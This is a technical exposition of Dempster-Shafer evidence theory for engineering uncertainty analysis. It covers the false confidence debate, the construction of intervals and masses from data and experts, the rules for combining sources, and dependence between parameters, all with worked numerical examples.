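An ordinary confidence interval meets this criterion when read as a Dempster-Shafer structure. A 95 per cent confidence interval gets a mass of 0.95, and the whole range of possible values gets the other 0.05. A false claim can get a belief of 0.95 only if every value in the interval satisfies it, which means the interval misses the true value. That happens at most 5 per cent of the time. For satellites, the equivalent is a region around each estimated position. Under the same assumption of normal errors, operators who manoeuvred whenever two regions of four standard deviations overlapped would keep the rate of collisions per encounter below 0.23 per cent.

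### Replies to the theorem

The false claim in the proof is arguably trivial, because nobody asks whether a parameter lies outside a tiny interval around its unknown true value. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the mere existence of such claims is no cause for alarm. They look for cases that would matter in practice, and find the worst ones when the quantity of interest is a nonlinear function of several parameters. In one simulation, the quantity was the product of two parameters, with a true value of 10 and a single observation for each parameter. An interval more than 12 wide around the true value almost always got less than half of the probability. In another, it was the ratio of two means, again with a true value of 10 but with 100 observations for each mean. The interval from 6 to 14 got at most 5 per cent of the probability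 in more than 80 per cent of the simulated data sets. This second case is extreme, because the mean in the denominator was tiny compared with its error. Still, engineering models are usually nonlinear functions of several parameters, so their users can't dismiss the problem.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) also concedes that the existence of such claims may not be serious in itself. It objects that people value a full probability distribution because it answers any question about the unknowns, yet nobody can list in advance the questions it will answer misleadingly.

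Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept that the Bayesian calculation fails for satellites, but attribute the failure to combining vague priors with a nonlinear quantity, the distance. They propose using a confidence distribution instead, which looks like a Bayesian posterior but is constructed to guarantee that its intervals cover the true value at their stated rate. They simulated satellites that were barely on a collision course. As the noise grew, the Bayesian probability of a miss rose. The confidence distribution gave "no collision" more than 95 per cent confidence in only about 5 per cent of the data sets.

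Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, answer that this works only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is below 2". When they set the true distance to 2, the confidence distribution tended to give a high probability to the false claim that the distance was at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. They admit that satellite operators care only about the one-sided question, so the proposal is workable there. They also warn that non-additive methods aren't automatically safe, and cite a set of probability bounds for estimating a proportion that also produces false confidence. A Dempster-Shafer structure therefore doesn't by itself protect against false confidence, and much depends on where its masses come from.

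Bayesians have a better defence when the prior rests on real frequencies. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) grants that false confidence does not arise if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. If operators knew how often objects in these orbits pass within a given distance of each other, they could use those frequencies as the prior. On average, one in every 200 encounters with a calculated collision probability of 0.5 per cent would then end in a collision. This defence does not apply to a flat prior chosen for lack of evidence.

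In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, NASA specialists Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) reply on practical grounds. They agree that a low collision probability from poor data does not guarantee safety. They compare it to the low probability that two cars in a large car park are side by side, which is low only because the car park is large. But they want positive evidence of danger before moving a satellite, because manoeuvres interrupt missions and carry their own risks, and operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which accounts for about 95 per cent of potential collisions. They tested a version of the overlap rule on past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft with poor position data. Two days before closest approach, the usual threshold would have required 48 manoeuvres and the overlap rule 364. Under NASA's current handbook,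 operators still plan a manoeuvre when the collision probability exceeds a threshold.

This reply does not affect the theorem, because it concerns what to do when the evidence supports neither "collision" nor "no collision". An operator can accept that the evidence supports neither and still decide not to move.

The theorem applies only to distributions inferred from random data. This limit matters for engineering parameters because an expert's opinion about one containment involves no repeated data. The theorem therefore doesn't directly rule out representing that opinion with a distribution.

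### The same evidence in four representations

In *An exploration of alternative approaches to the representation of uncertainty*, analysts at Sandia compared probability theory, evidence theory, possibility theory and interval analysis on several simple test problems. Each problem supplied vague information about the inputs from one or more equally credible sources. The analysts translated this information into each of the four forms and propagated it through the model by sampling. The results could look very different even though the starting information was the same, and the analysts warn that people may make bad decisions if they mistake one kind of result for another.

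Intervals with masses and a probability distribution can give quite different answers. Suppose one expert says that a containment will fail between 6 and 10 bar, another says between 7 and 9 bar, and we trust both equally. We want to know the probability that it fails at 6.5 bar or below.

| Representation | How it treats the two ranges | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Average of two uniform distributions | 0.0625 |
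| Evidence theory | A mass of 0.5 on each interval | Belief 0, plausibility 0.5 |
| Possibility theory | Possibility 1 from 7 to 9 bar, 0.5 elsewhere from 6 to 10 bar | Necessity 0, possibility 0.5 |
| Interval analysis | One interval from 6 to 10 bar | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Possibility theory gives each value a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, and the possibility of an event is the highest degree of any value in it. The necessity of an event is one minus the possibility of the opposite event. Possibility theory agrees with evidence theory here because one range lies inside the other, but the two theories can differ when ranges only partly overlap.

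The figure of 0.0625 looks the most informative because the uniform distributions add information that the experts didn't give. The interval result, in contrast, omits the second expert's view that failure below 7 bar won't happen.

*Quantification of margins and uncertainties*, a later Sandia paper on the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons, predicts that intervals and probability will remain the dominant tools. It also describes a role for other representations, especially evidence theory, when information is limited. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* reports that most of the literature uses probabilistic methods and that analysts have little practical guidance on choosing between methods.

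### Choosing a representation

Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, match the representation to what the analyst knows. They suggest an interval when there is very little knowledge, a distribution of personal belief when there is some, and evidence theory (among other options) when sources conflict. For a random quantity whose distribution has a known form but uncertain parameters, they suggest a p-box. Bruns, Paredis and Ferson (2006), in *Computational Methods for Decision Making Based on Imprecise Information*, likewise use intervals for pure lack of knowledge, distributions for variability and p-boxes for a mixture. Together with the arguments above, this suggests the following choices:

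| Evidence | Representation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Firm bounds, and no reason to favour any part of the range | Plain interval | A containment that fails between 6 and 10 bar |
| Several ranges, with a reason for the weight of each | Structure with masses | Readings from a crude gauge, or experts who disagree |
| A varying quantity whose distribution is only partly known | P-box | Normally distributed strengths with a mean between 45 and 55 |
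| Many measurements of a varying quantity, or probabilities that an expert can defend | Distribution | Wind directions from a long weather record |

A plain interval is a sensible starting point because it needs the fewest assumptions. If the model's output stays within the safe limit over the whole range, the analyst can stop there. But an interval rules out every value beyond its ends. If the engineers are only fairly sure of 6 to 10 bar, a Dempster-Shafer structure can express the doubt, for instance with a mass of 0.9 on [6, 10] and 0.1 on [4, 12]. The plausibility of failure at 5 bar or below is then 0.1 instead of 0.

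Masses need justification as much as distributions do. An analyst can base them on the share of readings that gave each interval, a confidence level or an expert's record of reliability. An analyst who can't explain why one interval gets 0.7 and another 0.3 has made up the numbers, like someone who assumes a uniform distribution without evidence, and would do better to use a single interval that covers both, without masses.

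Before choosing a distribution, the analyst should try others that fit the evidence equally well, such as a uniform distribution on 1/x instead of x, or one in which the parameters rise and fall together instead of varying independently. If the model's output barely changes, the distribution is harmless and takes much less computation to propagate. If the output changes from 0.03 per cent to 20 per cent, as it did for the ten numbers, it depends on an assumption that the evidence doesn't support, and the analyst should use intervals or a structure instead.

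## Getting intervals and masses from data and from several experts

The easiest way to get the intervals and masses of a Dempster-Shafer structure is to make them up from general knowledge of the problem. Ferson and colleagues observe in their 2003 handbook of construction methods that this is probably also the hardest way to defend to others. Measurements and specific questions to experts give better-supported results, but the guarantees differ between methods.

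### Measurements reported as intervals

Tony O'Hagan, who had doubted that the Sandia test problems resemble real information, challenged Ferson's group to say where intervals come from. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2007) answered with a list of everyday cases in *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty*. If a digital display reads 12.21, the value is between 12.205 and 12.215. A chemist who detects no trace of a substance knows only that its concentration is between zero and the instrument's detection limit. If an inspector finds a machine broken, it could have failed at any time since the last visit.

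With n such measurements of different items, each interval gets a mass of 1/n. Ferson and colleagues give an example with 15 measurements and their error margins:

[0, 6], [3, 13], [6, 16], [10, 18], [11, 19], [11, 19], [12, 20], [14, 20], [16, 22], [17, 23], [19, 23], [23, 27], [27, 29], [31, 33], [37, 39].

Each interval gets a mass of 1/15, except [11, 19], which occurs twice and gets 2/15. Eight of the 15 intervals end at or below 20, so the belief that X is at most 20 is 8/15, or 0.53. Eleven start at or below 20, so the plausibility is 11/15, or 0.73. An analyst who counted only the midpoints, ignoring the error margins, would get 0.67.

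If every interval contains its true value, the share of these 15 items at or below 20 must lie between the two bounds, and the data do not allow narrower ones. This guarantee covers only the measured items, and the bounds are not much use unless the intervals have two finite ends. If a component is still working when a test stops, its lifetime has no known upper limit, so the analyst has to get one from another source.

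This method suits a quantity that varies from item to item. Suppose instead that the 15 intervals were repeated readings of one fixed number. That number can't lie in both [0, 6] and [37, 39], so at least one of the error margins must be too small. Giving each interval a mass of 1/15 would hide this mistake by treating it as variation. If every interval does contain the number, then the number lies where they all overlap, and a single interval describes it.

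### Bounds for small samples

Usually the measured items are a sample from a larger population, and another sample would have given different intervals. Kolmogorov-Smirnov bounds allow for this by widening the cumulative belief and plausibility functions by a fixed margin D:

lower bound = max(0, CBF(x) − D),

upper bound = min(1, CPF(x) + D).

The margin D depends on the sample size and the chosen confidence level. For 15 measurements and 95 per cent confidence, D is 0.338. This widens the bounds on the probability that X is at most 20 from between 0.53 and 0.73 for the measured items to between 0.20 and 1 for the population. For larger samples, D is roughly 1.36/√n, so halving it takes four times as many measurements.

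These bounds need no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the items must be independent random draws from the population. If the analyst drew many samples and constructed the bounds from each, at least 95 per cent of the bounds would enclose the whole true distribution.

The bounds are weak in the tails, where the upper bound never falls below 0.338 however small x is, and the lower bound never rises above 0.662 however large x is. About a third of the mass therefore belongs to intervals with no lower end, and another third to intervals with no upper end, until the analyst sets limits on physical grounds. The choice of limits can greatly affect the results. If all values must lie between 0 and 39, the mean of the population in the example lies between about 7 and 30. If values up to 100 are possible, the same data give an upper bound on the mean of about 51.

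The guarantee also weakens when a model has several such parameters. With ten parameters and a separate sample for each, the chance that all ten sets of 95 per cent bounds enclose the truth is about 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. To be 95 per cent sure of all ten, the analyst would need about 99.5 per cent confidence for each.

A much narrower alternative, which goes back to Laplace, gives each of the 15 intervals a mass of 1/16 and the whole real line the remaining 1/16, so the probability of a value up to 20 lies between 0.50 and 0.75. This answers the different question of where the next measured item will fall. Ferson and colleagues doubt the method even for this use, because it assumes that the next value is equally likely to fall in each gap between the earlier ones.

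For a parameter with one fixed value, such as the failure probability θ of a type of valve, Cuzzolin describes a method that Shafer proposed. The likelihood of θ is the probability that the observed data would have had if θ were the true value. The plausibility of θ is its likelihood divided by the largest likelihood that any value reaches. Suppose 2 valves out of 10 fail a test. The likelihood is then proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁸, which is largest at θ = 0.2, and the plausibility of θ = 0.5 is

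(0.5² × 0.5⁸) / (0.2² × 0.8⁸) ≈ 0.15.

The values with a plausibility of at least 0.15 run from about 0.04 to 0.5, so the belief that θ lies in this range is about 0.85. Repeating this at other levels gives nested intervals, whose masses are the differences between successive levels. Cuzzolin reports the major objection that the method does not fit well with Dempster's rule. If an analyst builds one structure from each half of the data and combines them by this rule, the result can differ from a structure built from all the data.

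### A known range with a median or a mean

Sometimes the analyst has no measurements but knows a few features of the distribution. Suppose an engineer says that a containment will fail between 6 and 10 bar, and that it is as likely to fail below 8 bar as above. These three numbers, a minimum, a median and a maximum, give the structure

{([6, 8], 0.5), ([8, 10], 0.5)}.

The plausibility that the containment fails at 7 bar or below is 0.5, whereas the range alone would give 1. If the engineer can only place the median between 7.5 and 8.5 bar, the intervals overlap:

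{([6, 8.5], 0.5), ([7.5, 10], 0.5)}.

The plausibility of failure at 7 bar or below is still 0.5, but the belief in failure at 8 bar or below drops from 0.5 to 0.

If the three numbers are right, these bounds are certain to contain the true probability, and they are as narrow as the numbers allow. The range is the hardest part to get right, because the largest value anyone has seen may be well below the largest possible value. *CONSTRUCTOR* (Ferson, Hajagos and colleagues, 2005), the manual for a program that turns such statements into structures, also cites many studies in which experts underestimated their own uncertainty. If the range is too narrow, the bounds may not contain the true probability.

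A mean can replace the median. Take a population of similar vessels that fail between 6 and 10 bar, and at 8 bar on average. To find the largest possible share p that fails at 7 bar or below, let that share fail at exactly 7 bar and all the others at 10 bar, since this arrangement leaves the most room for early failures. The mean must still be 8, so

7p + 10(1 − p) = 8,

which gives p = 2/3. Repeating this for every pressure x gives an upper bound on the CDF of 2/(10 − x) from 6 to 8 bar, and 1 above that. The same argument from the other end gives a lower bound of 0 below 8 bar and (x − 8)/(x − 6) from there until just below 10 bar, where it jumps to 1.

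### Cutting a p-box into slices

These two curves form a p-box. To keep the guarantee when slicing it into a structure, the analyst rounds the ends of each interval outward, as Williamson and Downs proposed. The lower end of an interval comes from the upper bound on the CDF, read at the bottom of the slice. The upper end comes from the lower bound, read at the top. With four slices of height 0.25, the vessels give

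{([6, 8.67], 0.25), ([6, 10], 0.5), ([7.33, 10], 0.25)}.

The two middle slices produce the same interval, so it gets a mass of 0.5.

In this structure, the plausibility of failure at 7 bar or below is 0.75, compared with an exact bound of 2/3. With 100 slices, the plausibility is 0.67. Outward rounding can widen the bounds on such a probability by at most the height of one slice, and it never narrows them.

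The four-slice structure loses some of what the analyst knew. It allows any mean from 6.3 to 9.7 bar, although we started from a mean of exactly 8. Most of this loss occurs before slicing, because the p-box already contains many distributions with other means. If the question is about the mean, the analyst should use the original information.

An analyst often has enough information to use more than one of these methods. Ferson and colleagues recommend using all of them and keeping only the values that every result allows. If each set of bounds is certain to contain the truth, their overlap is too, though narrower bounds may be possible. If any of the bounds are statistical, the overlap is no more certain than they are.

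### Four experts on one parameter

Helton and colleagues show how to turn quite different statements from several people into one structure. Four experts describe the same parameter, here rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Expert | Statement as intervals and masses | Belief in [0, 0.5] | Plausibility of [0, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 on [0, 1] | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 on each of [0, 0.2], [0.2, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6], [0.6, 0.8], [0.8, 1] | 0.4 | 0.6 |
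| 3 | 0.05 on [0, 0.1], 0.2 on [0.1, 0.4], 0.5 on [0.4, 0.6], 0.2 on [0.6, 0.9], 0.05 on [0.9, 1] | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.2 on each of [0.4, 0.6], [0.3, 0.7], [0.2, 0.8], [0.1, 0.9], [0, 1] | 0 | 1 |

Expert 1 knows only the range. Experts 2 and 3 divide the range into pieces and give a probability for each piece, without saying how that probability is spread inside it. Expert 4 gives nested intervals, which suit someone who has a best guess but is unsure how far off it may be. The belief is 0.2 for [0.4, 0.6], 0.4 for [0.3, 0.7], and so on up to 1 for the whole range. An interviewer could get these numbers by asking how confident the expert is in each of a series of increasingly wide intervals.

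Helton and colleagues trust the experts equally, so they add up the masses that each interval receives and divide by four. The experts name 16 intervals in total, but three of them name [0.4, 0.6] and two name [0, 1], which leaves 13 focal elements:

| Intervals | Mass of each |
|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.3 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.225 |
| [0, 0.2], [0.2, 0.4], [0.6, 0.8], [0.8, 1], [0.1, 0.4], [0.6, 0.9], [0.3, 0.7], [0.2, 0.8], [0.1, 0.9] | 0.05 |
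| [0, 0.1], [0.9, 1] | 0.0125 |

Four intervals lie wholly in the lower half of the range: [0, 0.2], [0.2, 0.4], [0.1, 0.4] and [0, 0.1]. The belief in the lower half is therefore 3 × 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.1625. Another four intervals, with the same total mass, lie wholly in the upper half, so the plausibility of the lower half is 1 − 0.1625 = 0.8375. This belief and plausibility are the averages of the four experts' beliefs and plausibilities for the lower half.

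Expert 1 gives no information beyond the range, but leaving out this expert's statement would narrow the bounds considerably, to 0.22 and 0.78. The analyst can drop the statement if the expert has never studied the parameter, because the expert has then in effect abstained. But if the expert has studied it and concluded that nobody can know more than the range, the statement contradicts the other three and should count.

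Helton and colleagues use this structure for all 16 uncertain parameters of a fire-safety model, each on its own scale. They chose the same structure for every parameter for simplicity, and note that real experts would not describe every parameter in the same way.

### Averaging, envelope and intersection

Averaging is one of several ways to combine sources, and each rests on a different assumption about which sources are right.

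The general formula for averaging n sources is

m(A) = w₁m₁(A) + w₂m₂(A) + … + wₙmₙ(A),

where the weights w add up to one. Ferson and colleagues think averaging is appropriate only if the sources disagree because the quantity really varies. For example, one source may describe a material in summer and another in winter, and the weights are then the shares of the year. For a fixed parameter, they regard averaging as the same mistake as putting a probability distribution on ignorance.

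This objection also applies to the four experts, because the parameters they assess have fixed values. The average is defensible if each weight is the analyst's probability that the corresponding expert is the one to trust. The width of an expert's intervals is a poor basis for these weights, since the expert who best understands how much can go wrong may give wide intervals.

The envelope is for cases where at least one source is right but nobody knows which. Ferson and colleagues give the example of water in a sealed compartment, which must have come from either a leak or condensation. For plain intervals, the envelope runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. For structures, the analyst takes the lowest belief and the highest plausibility that any source gives to X ≤ x, for every x, and slices the resulting p-box. The envelope of the four experts' structures gives the lower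 half a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, because one very wide estimate can always determine the result alone, and here Expert 1's does.

Intersection assumes that every source is right. It takes the highest belief and the lowest plausibility, which for the lower half are Expert 2's 0.4 and 0.6. This gives the narrowest bounds of the three rules and suits measurements or physical limits that the analyst trusts completely. It is risky for expert opinion because one overconfident expert can exclude the true value. When sources contradict each other outright, intersection gives no answer, which is still useful because it proves that at least one source is wrong.

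### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Dempster's rule treats each structure as a separate piece of evidence about the same quantity. It pairs every interval B from one source with every interval C from the other, multiplies their masses and gives the product to the overlap of B and C. Some pairs don't overlap, and their products add up to the conflict K. The rule discards this mass and scales up the rest so that it again adds up to one:

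m(A) = (sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A) / (1 − K).

Suppose a test on the steel of a containment supports failure between 6 and 9 bar with a mass of 0.8, and a test on a scale model supports failure between 7 and 10 bar with a mass of 0.7. Each test may be faulty, so the remaining 0.2 and 0.3 go to the wide interval [4, 12]. The rule gives

{([7, 9], 0.56), ([6, 9], 0.24), ([7, 10], 0.14), ([4, 12], 0.06)}.

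The belief that the containment fails between 6 and 10 bar is now 0.94, higher than either test gives alone. The remaining 0.06 is the probability that both tests are faulty (0.2 × 0.3).

That multiplication requires the sources to be independent. If the model test is faulty whenever the steel test is, perhaps because both laboratories relied on the same wrong certificate, the chance that both are faulty is 0.2 and the belief should be only 0.8. Experts who have read the same reports are not independent either. Averaging avoids this problem, because two identical structures average to the same structure whether or not their sources are independent. For the same reason, averaging does not strengthen the belief when two independent sources agree.

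Ronald Yager proposed a more cautious version of Dempster's rule. It multiplies the masses in the same way, but treats the conflict K as ignorance, giving it to the whole range of possible values instead of discarding it. The two rules agree when there is no conflict, as with the two tests. The analyst can add sources one at a time in any order with Dempster's rule, but has to combine them all in one step with Yager's, because the result can otherwise depend on the order.

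### When sources conflict

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published a famous example against Dempster's rule. Ferson and colleagues give a version with intervals:

source 1: {([1, 2], 0.999), ([3, 4], 0.001)},

source 2: {([3, 4], 0.001), ([5, 6], 0.999)}.

Both sources consider [3, 4] very improbable, giving it a mass of 0.001. It is also the only interval they share, so the rule keeps only the product 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The other products add up to the conflict K, which is 0.999999. Dividing by 1 − K raises the mass of [3, 4] from one in a million to 1, so under this rule the number certainly lies between 3 and 4.

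*An introduction to DSmT* (2009), a text on a rival theory of evidence, generalises the example and shows that the result is the same for any positive masses on the shared interval, however small. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) calls this independence from the input masses difficult to accept in practical applications. *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* points out that rounding errors can also make the result unstable when K is close to 1, because the computer then divides by a tiny number.

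Defenders reply that the rule applies only to independent and reliable sources, a condition also found in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017). Source 1 puts no mass on values above 4, and source 2 puts none on values below 3. If both are completely reliable, the number must lie between 3 and 4, even if that is surprising. On this view, the arithmetic is correct and the mistake is trusting both sources completely, since a conflict of 0.999999 is strong evidence that at least one of them is wrong.

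The reply is a good one, because a little doubt about the sources changes the result completely. Suppose we think each source has a 5 per cent chance of being worthless, and that the number could be anything from 0 to 10. We multiply each source's masses by 0.95 and put the remaining 0.05 on [0, 10]. Dempster's rule then gives

{([1, 2], 0.487), ([5, 6], 0.487), ([0, 10], 0.026), ([3, 4], 0.001)},

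with masses rounded to three places. The belief in [3, 4] has dropped from 1 to about 0.001, and the combined structure says what most people would: one source is probably right, and we can't tell which.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that good information about the sources' reliability helps, but maintains that the rule still has a problem when conflict remains high. It also objects to the common advice to check K before trusting the result, because any threshold for an acceptable K is arbitrary. A fixed threshold would be a crude test, since two sources that agree perfectly, each assigning a mass of 0.2 to each of the same five disjoint intervals, have a K of 0.8. The size of K is still worth reporting because, as *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* notes, dividing by 1 − K hides the conflict from anyone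 who sees only the result.

The other rules give unsurprising results on Zadeh's example. Averaging gives 0.4995 to each of [1, 2] and [5, 6] and 0.001 to [3, 4]. Yager's rule puts nearly all the mass on the whole range, as if we had learned almost nothing from the two sources together. Philippe Smets suggested leaving the conflicting mass unassigned, as a sign that the true answer may not be among the ones considered. That makes sense for a list of possible diagnoses, but less for a physical parameter whose range already includes every possible value.

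Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns each product of masses to the union of the two intervals instead of their overlap. This avoids conflict, but it can reduce the mass on an interval even when the sources agree exactly. Jon Helton gave Ferson's group an example in which two sources each put 0.5 on [0, 1] and 0.5 on the whole real line. The rule leaves only 0.25 on [0, 1], while Dempster's rule gives 0.75 and averaging gives 0.5.

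### The sources for a and b

In the test problem y = (a + b)^a, two sources describe a and three describe b. Terejanu and colleagues give them as follows:

| Source | Intervals and masses |
|---|---|
| A₁ | 1 on [0.6, 0.9] |
| A₂ | 0.2 on [0.1, 0.5], 0.8 on [0.5, 1] |
| B₁ | 0.1 on [0.3, 0.5], 0.9 on [0.6, 0.8] |
| B₂ | 0.1 on [0.2, 0.4], 0.7 on [0.4, 0.6], 0.2 on [0.6, 1] |
| B₃ | 1/3 on each of [0, 0.2], [0.2, 0.4], [0.3, 0.5] |

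They assume that the sources are equally reliable and average them, which gives three focal elements for a:

{([0.1, 0.5], 0.1), ([0.5, 1], 0.4), ([0.6, 0.9], 0.5)},

and six for b, each with a third of the total mass that the three sources give it:

| Interval for b | Mass from B₁ | Mass from B₂ | Mass from B₃ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| [0.2, 0.4] | 0 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.144 |
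| [0.3, 0.5] | 0.1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.144 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.233 |
| [0.6, 0.8] | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| [0.6, 1] | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.067 |

Dempster's rule gives a very different result. For a, the interval [0.6, 0.9] doesn't overlap [0.1, 0.5], so K is 0.2, and all the remaining mass goes to [0.6, 0.9]. The combined structure is {([0.6, 0.9], 1)}. The rule treats A₁'s claim of certainty as correct, so the mass that A₂ put on low values disappears.

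For b the conflict is far worse. B₃ rules out everything above 0.5, while B₁ puts 0.9 of its mass on values from 0.6 to 0.8. Only three overlaps survive:

| Overlap | Product of masses | Mass after division by 1 − K |
|---|---|---|
| [0.3, 0.4] | 0.0067 | 0.125 |
| The single value 0.4 | 0.0233 | 0.4375 |
| [0.4, 0.5] | 0.0233 | 0.4375 |

The products add up to 0.053, so the rule discards 94.7 per cent of the mass as conflict and bases the result on the remaining 5.3 per cent. Nearly half of the final mass is assigned to the single value 0.4 because [0.2, 0.4] and [0.4, 0.6] touch there, though no source singled out that value. If the intervals stopped just short of touching, that mass would vanish and K would rise to 97 per cent.

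The choice of rule largely determines what the analyst concludes about b. For the claim that b is at most 0.5, the five rules give:

| Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.10 | 1 |
| Intersection | No result | No result |
| Dempster's rule | 1 | 1 |
| Yager's rule | 0.05 | 1 |

Dempster's rule is hard to defend here, because the conflict is strong evidence against its assumption that all three sources are reliable. Averaging is easier to defend, but its result depends heavily on the weights. The belief that b is at most 0.5 is 0.1 for B₁, 0.1 for B₂ and 1 for B₃, so an analyst could get any belief from 0.1 to 1 by choosing the weights. Equal weights are a convention, and nothing in the test problem supports them or any other choice.

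In a real study, the analyst should check with the people behind B₁ and B₃ before combining anything, since one of them may have misread the question or used the wrong units. If they still disagree, the analyst can leave the sources separate and run the model once for each pairing of a source for a with a source for b. The test problem needs only six such analyses, but three parameters with five sources each would need 125.

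## Joining several parameters when their dependence is known or unknown

The analyst must then combine the separate structures into one whose focal elements are boxes, each made of one interval from each parameter. In the test problem, three intervals for a and six for b give 18 boxes, one of which pairs a in [0.6, 0.9] with b in [0.6, 0.8]. The intervals alone determine the boxes, but their masses also depend on how the parameters are related.

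### Product masses

If the parameters are independent, the mass of a box is the product of the masses of its sides:

m(A × B) = m₁(A) × m₂(B).

The box just mentioned gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. With more parameters, the product has one factor for each.

For a smaller example, let X and Y each have the structure {([1, 2], 0.5), ([4, 5], 0.5)}, and suppose a system fails if X + Y is at least 8. The four boxes each have a mass of 0.25. The sum lies between 2 and 4 if both parameters are low, between 5 and 7 if one is low and the other high, and between 8 and 10 if both are high. Only the last box reaches 8, and every sum in it is at least 8, so the belief and plausibility of failure are both 0.25.

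The two bounds coincide, so the probability looks exact even though we know X and Y only roughly. They coincide because the limit happens not to fall inside any of the output intervals, and because we assumed independence.

### Independent evidence about fixed numbers

Independence normally describes quantities that vary. A parameter with one fixed value can't vary with another, but the evidence about the two can still be dependent. On Shafer's reading of masses, multiplying the two parameters' masses requires the same assumption as Dempster's rule, that errors in the two sources of evidence are unrelated.

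Suppose the sources for two parameters are each reliable with probability 0.9, and the system can fail only if both are wrong. Multiplying the masses, as if the sources were independent, gives a plausibility of failure of 0.01. But if one laboratory measured both parameters with the same gauge, and only a faulty gauge could make either result wrong, the plausibility is 0.1.

Averaging experts' assessments can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose two equally credible experts assess both X and Y. The first gives [1, 2] for each parameter and the second gives [4, 5] for each. Averaging produces the same structures as in the small example. But if the weight of 0.5 is the probability that an expert is the one to trust, the same expert is right about both parameters. The both-low box and the both-high box should then each have a mass of 0.5, and the probability of failure is 0.5 instead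 of 0.25. The analyst can avoid this mistake by first joining each expert's structures across the parameters and then averaging the results.

Couso (2007), in *Independence concepts in evidence theory*, distinguishes independence between variables from independence between their observations, and shows that neither implies the other. For example, the strength and stiffness of a steel may vary together from batch to batch, while two laboratories measure them with unrelated errors.

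### Dependence inside a box

Even when product masses are correct, the values inside a box may depend on each other. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrate this with two urns of ten balls each. The first has five red balls, two white ones and three of unknown colour. The second has three red, three white and four unknown. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and we want the probability that the colours match.

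In one version, called random-set independence, the balls of unknown colour are still unpainted when they are drawn. The two draws are independent, but afterwards someone paints any unpainted ball red or white by a procedure we know nothing about. The masses multiply, so the probability of drawing two unpainted balls is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If at least one ball is unpainted, the painter can look at both and make the colours match or differ. A match therefore has a belief of 0.21 and a plausibility of 0.79.

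In another version, every ball already has a colour, but we don't know some of the colours. Nobody can choose one ball's colour to match or differ from the other's, so with independent draws the probability of a match lies between 0.38 and 0.62. Under this assumption, called strong independence, each quantity has its own distribution, possibly unknown, and the joint distribution is the product of the two.

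Building on work by Thomas Fetz, Couso describes three conditions that together make two quantities fully independent:

- The masses of the boxes multiply.
- Within each box, the choice of one value does not affect the choice of the other.
- The choice of one value does not depend on which interval the other quantity falls in.

Product masses guarantee only the first condition. For example, a painter may have to colour the unpainted balls in a pair. If both are unpainted, the painter tosses a separate coin for each, which satisfies the second condition. If only one is unpainted, the painter copies the colour of the other, which violates the third.

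The difference matters when the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a product XY, where X lies in [−1, 1] and Y has the structure {([−1, 0], 0.5), ([0, 1], 0.5)}. Under random-set independence, XY could always be positive, because X could take the same sign as Y every time. Under strong independence, the sign of X can't depend on the sign of Y, so the probability that XY is positive is at most 0.5. Roy and Balch mention a practical case, an instrument with a fixed but unknown bias and a random error. The bias can't vary with the error in each reading.

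If the output rises with every parameter, as a sum does, both kinds of independence give the same bounds on the probability of exceeding a limit. The output in each box is then largest when every parameter is at its upper end and smallest when every parameter is at its lower end. An analyst can set all parameters to their upper ends, or all to their lower ends, without making any of them depend on another.

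Couso, Moral and Walley disagree about which concept of independence to use for fixed constants. Walley favours epistemic independence, which requires only that learning one value would not change our uncertainty about the other. This concept gives a range of 0.32 to 0.68 for the urns. Couso and Moral think strong independence is justified whenever causally unrelated processes produce the two values. An analyst who can't decide can use product masses, whose bounds also hold under the two stricter concepts, according to Ferson and colleagues.

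An analyst should treat an unknown number that appears twice in a model as one parameter, not as two independent ones. Suppose two urns have the same composition, each with five red balls, two white ones and three of unknown colour. The probability of drawing a white ball from the first and a red one from the second is between 0.16 and 0.25. Treating the two compositions as unrelated widens this to between 0.1 and 0.4. Similarly, if two pumps of the same type share one unknown failure probability, that probability is one parameter and needs one structure.

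### No assumption about dependence

If the analyst knows nothing about the dependence, the box masses can take any values that agree with the separate structures. Let pᵢ be the mass of interval i for X, qⱼ the mass of interval j for Y, and mᵢⱼ the mass of the box they form. The conditions are

mᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every box,

mᵢ₁ + mᵢ₂ + … = pᵢ for every interval of X,

m₁ⱼ + m₂ⱼ + … = qⱼ for every interval of Y.

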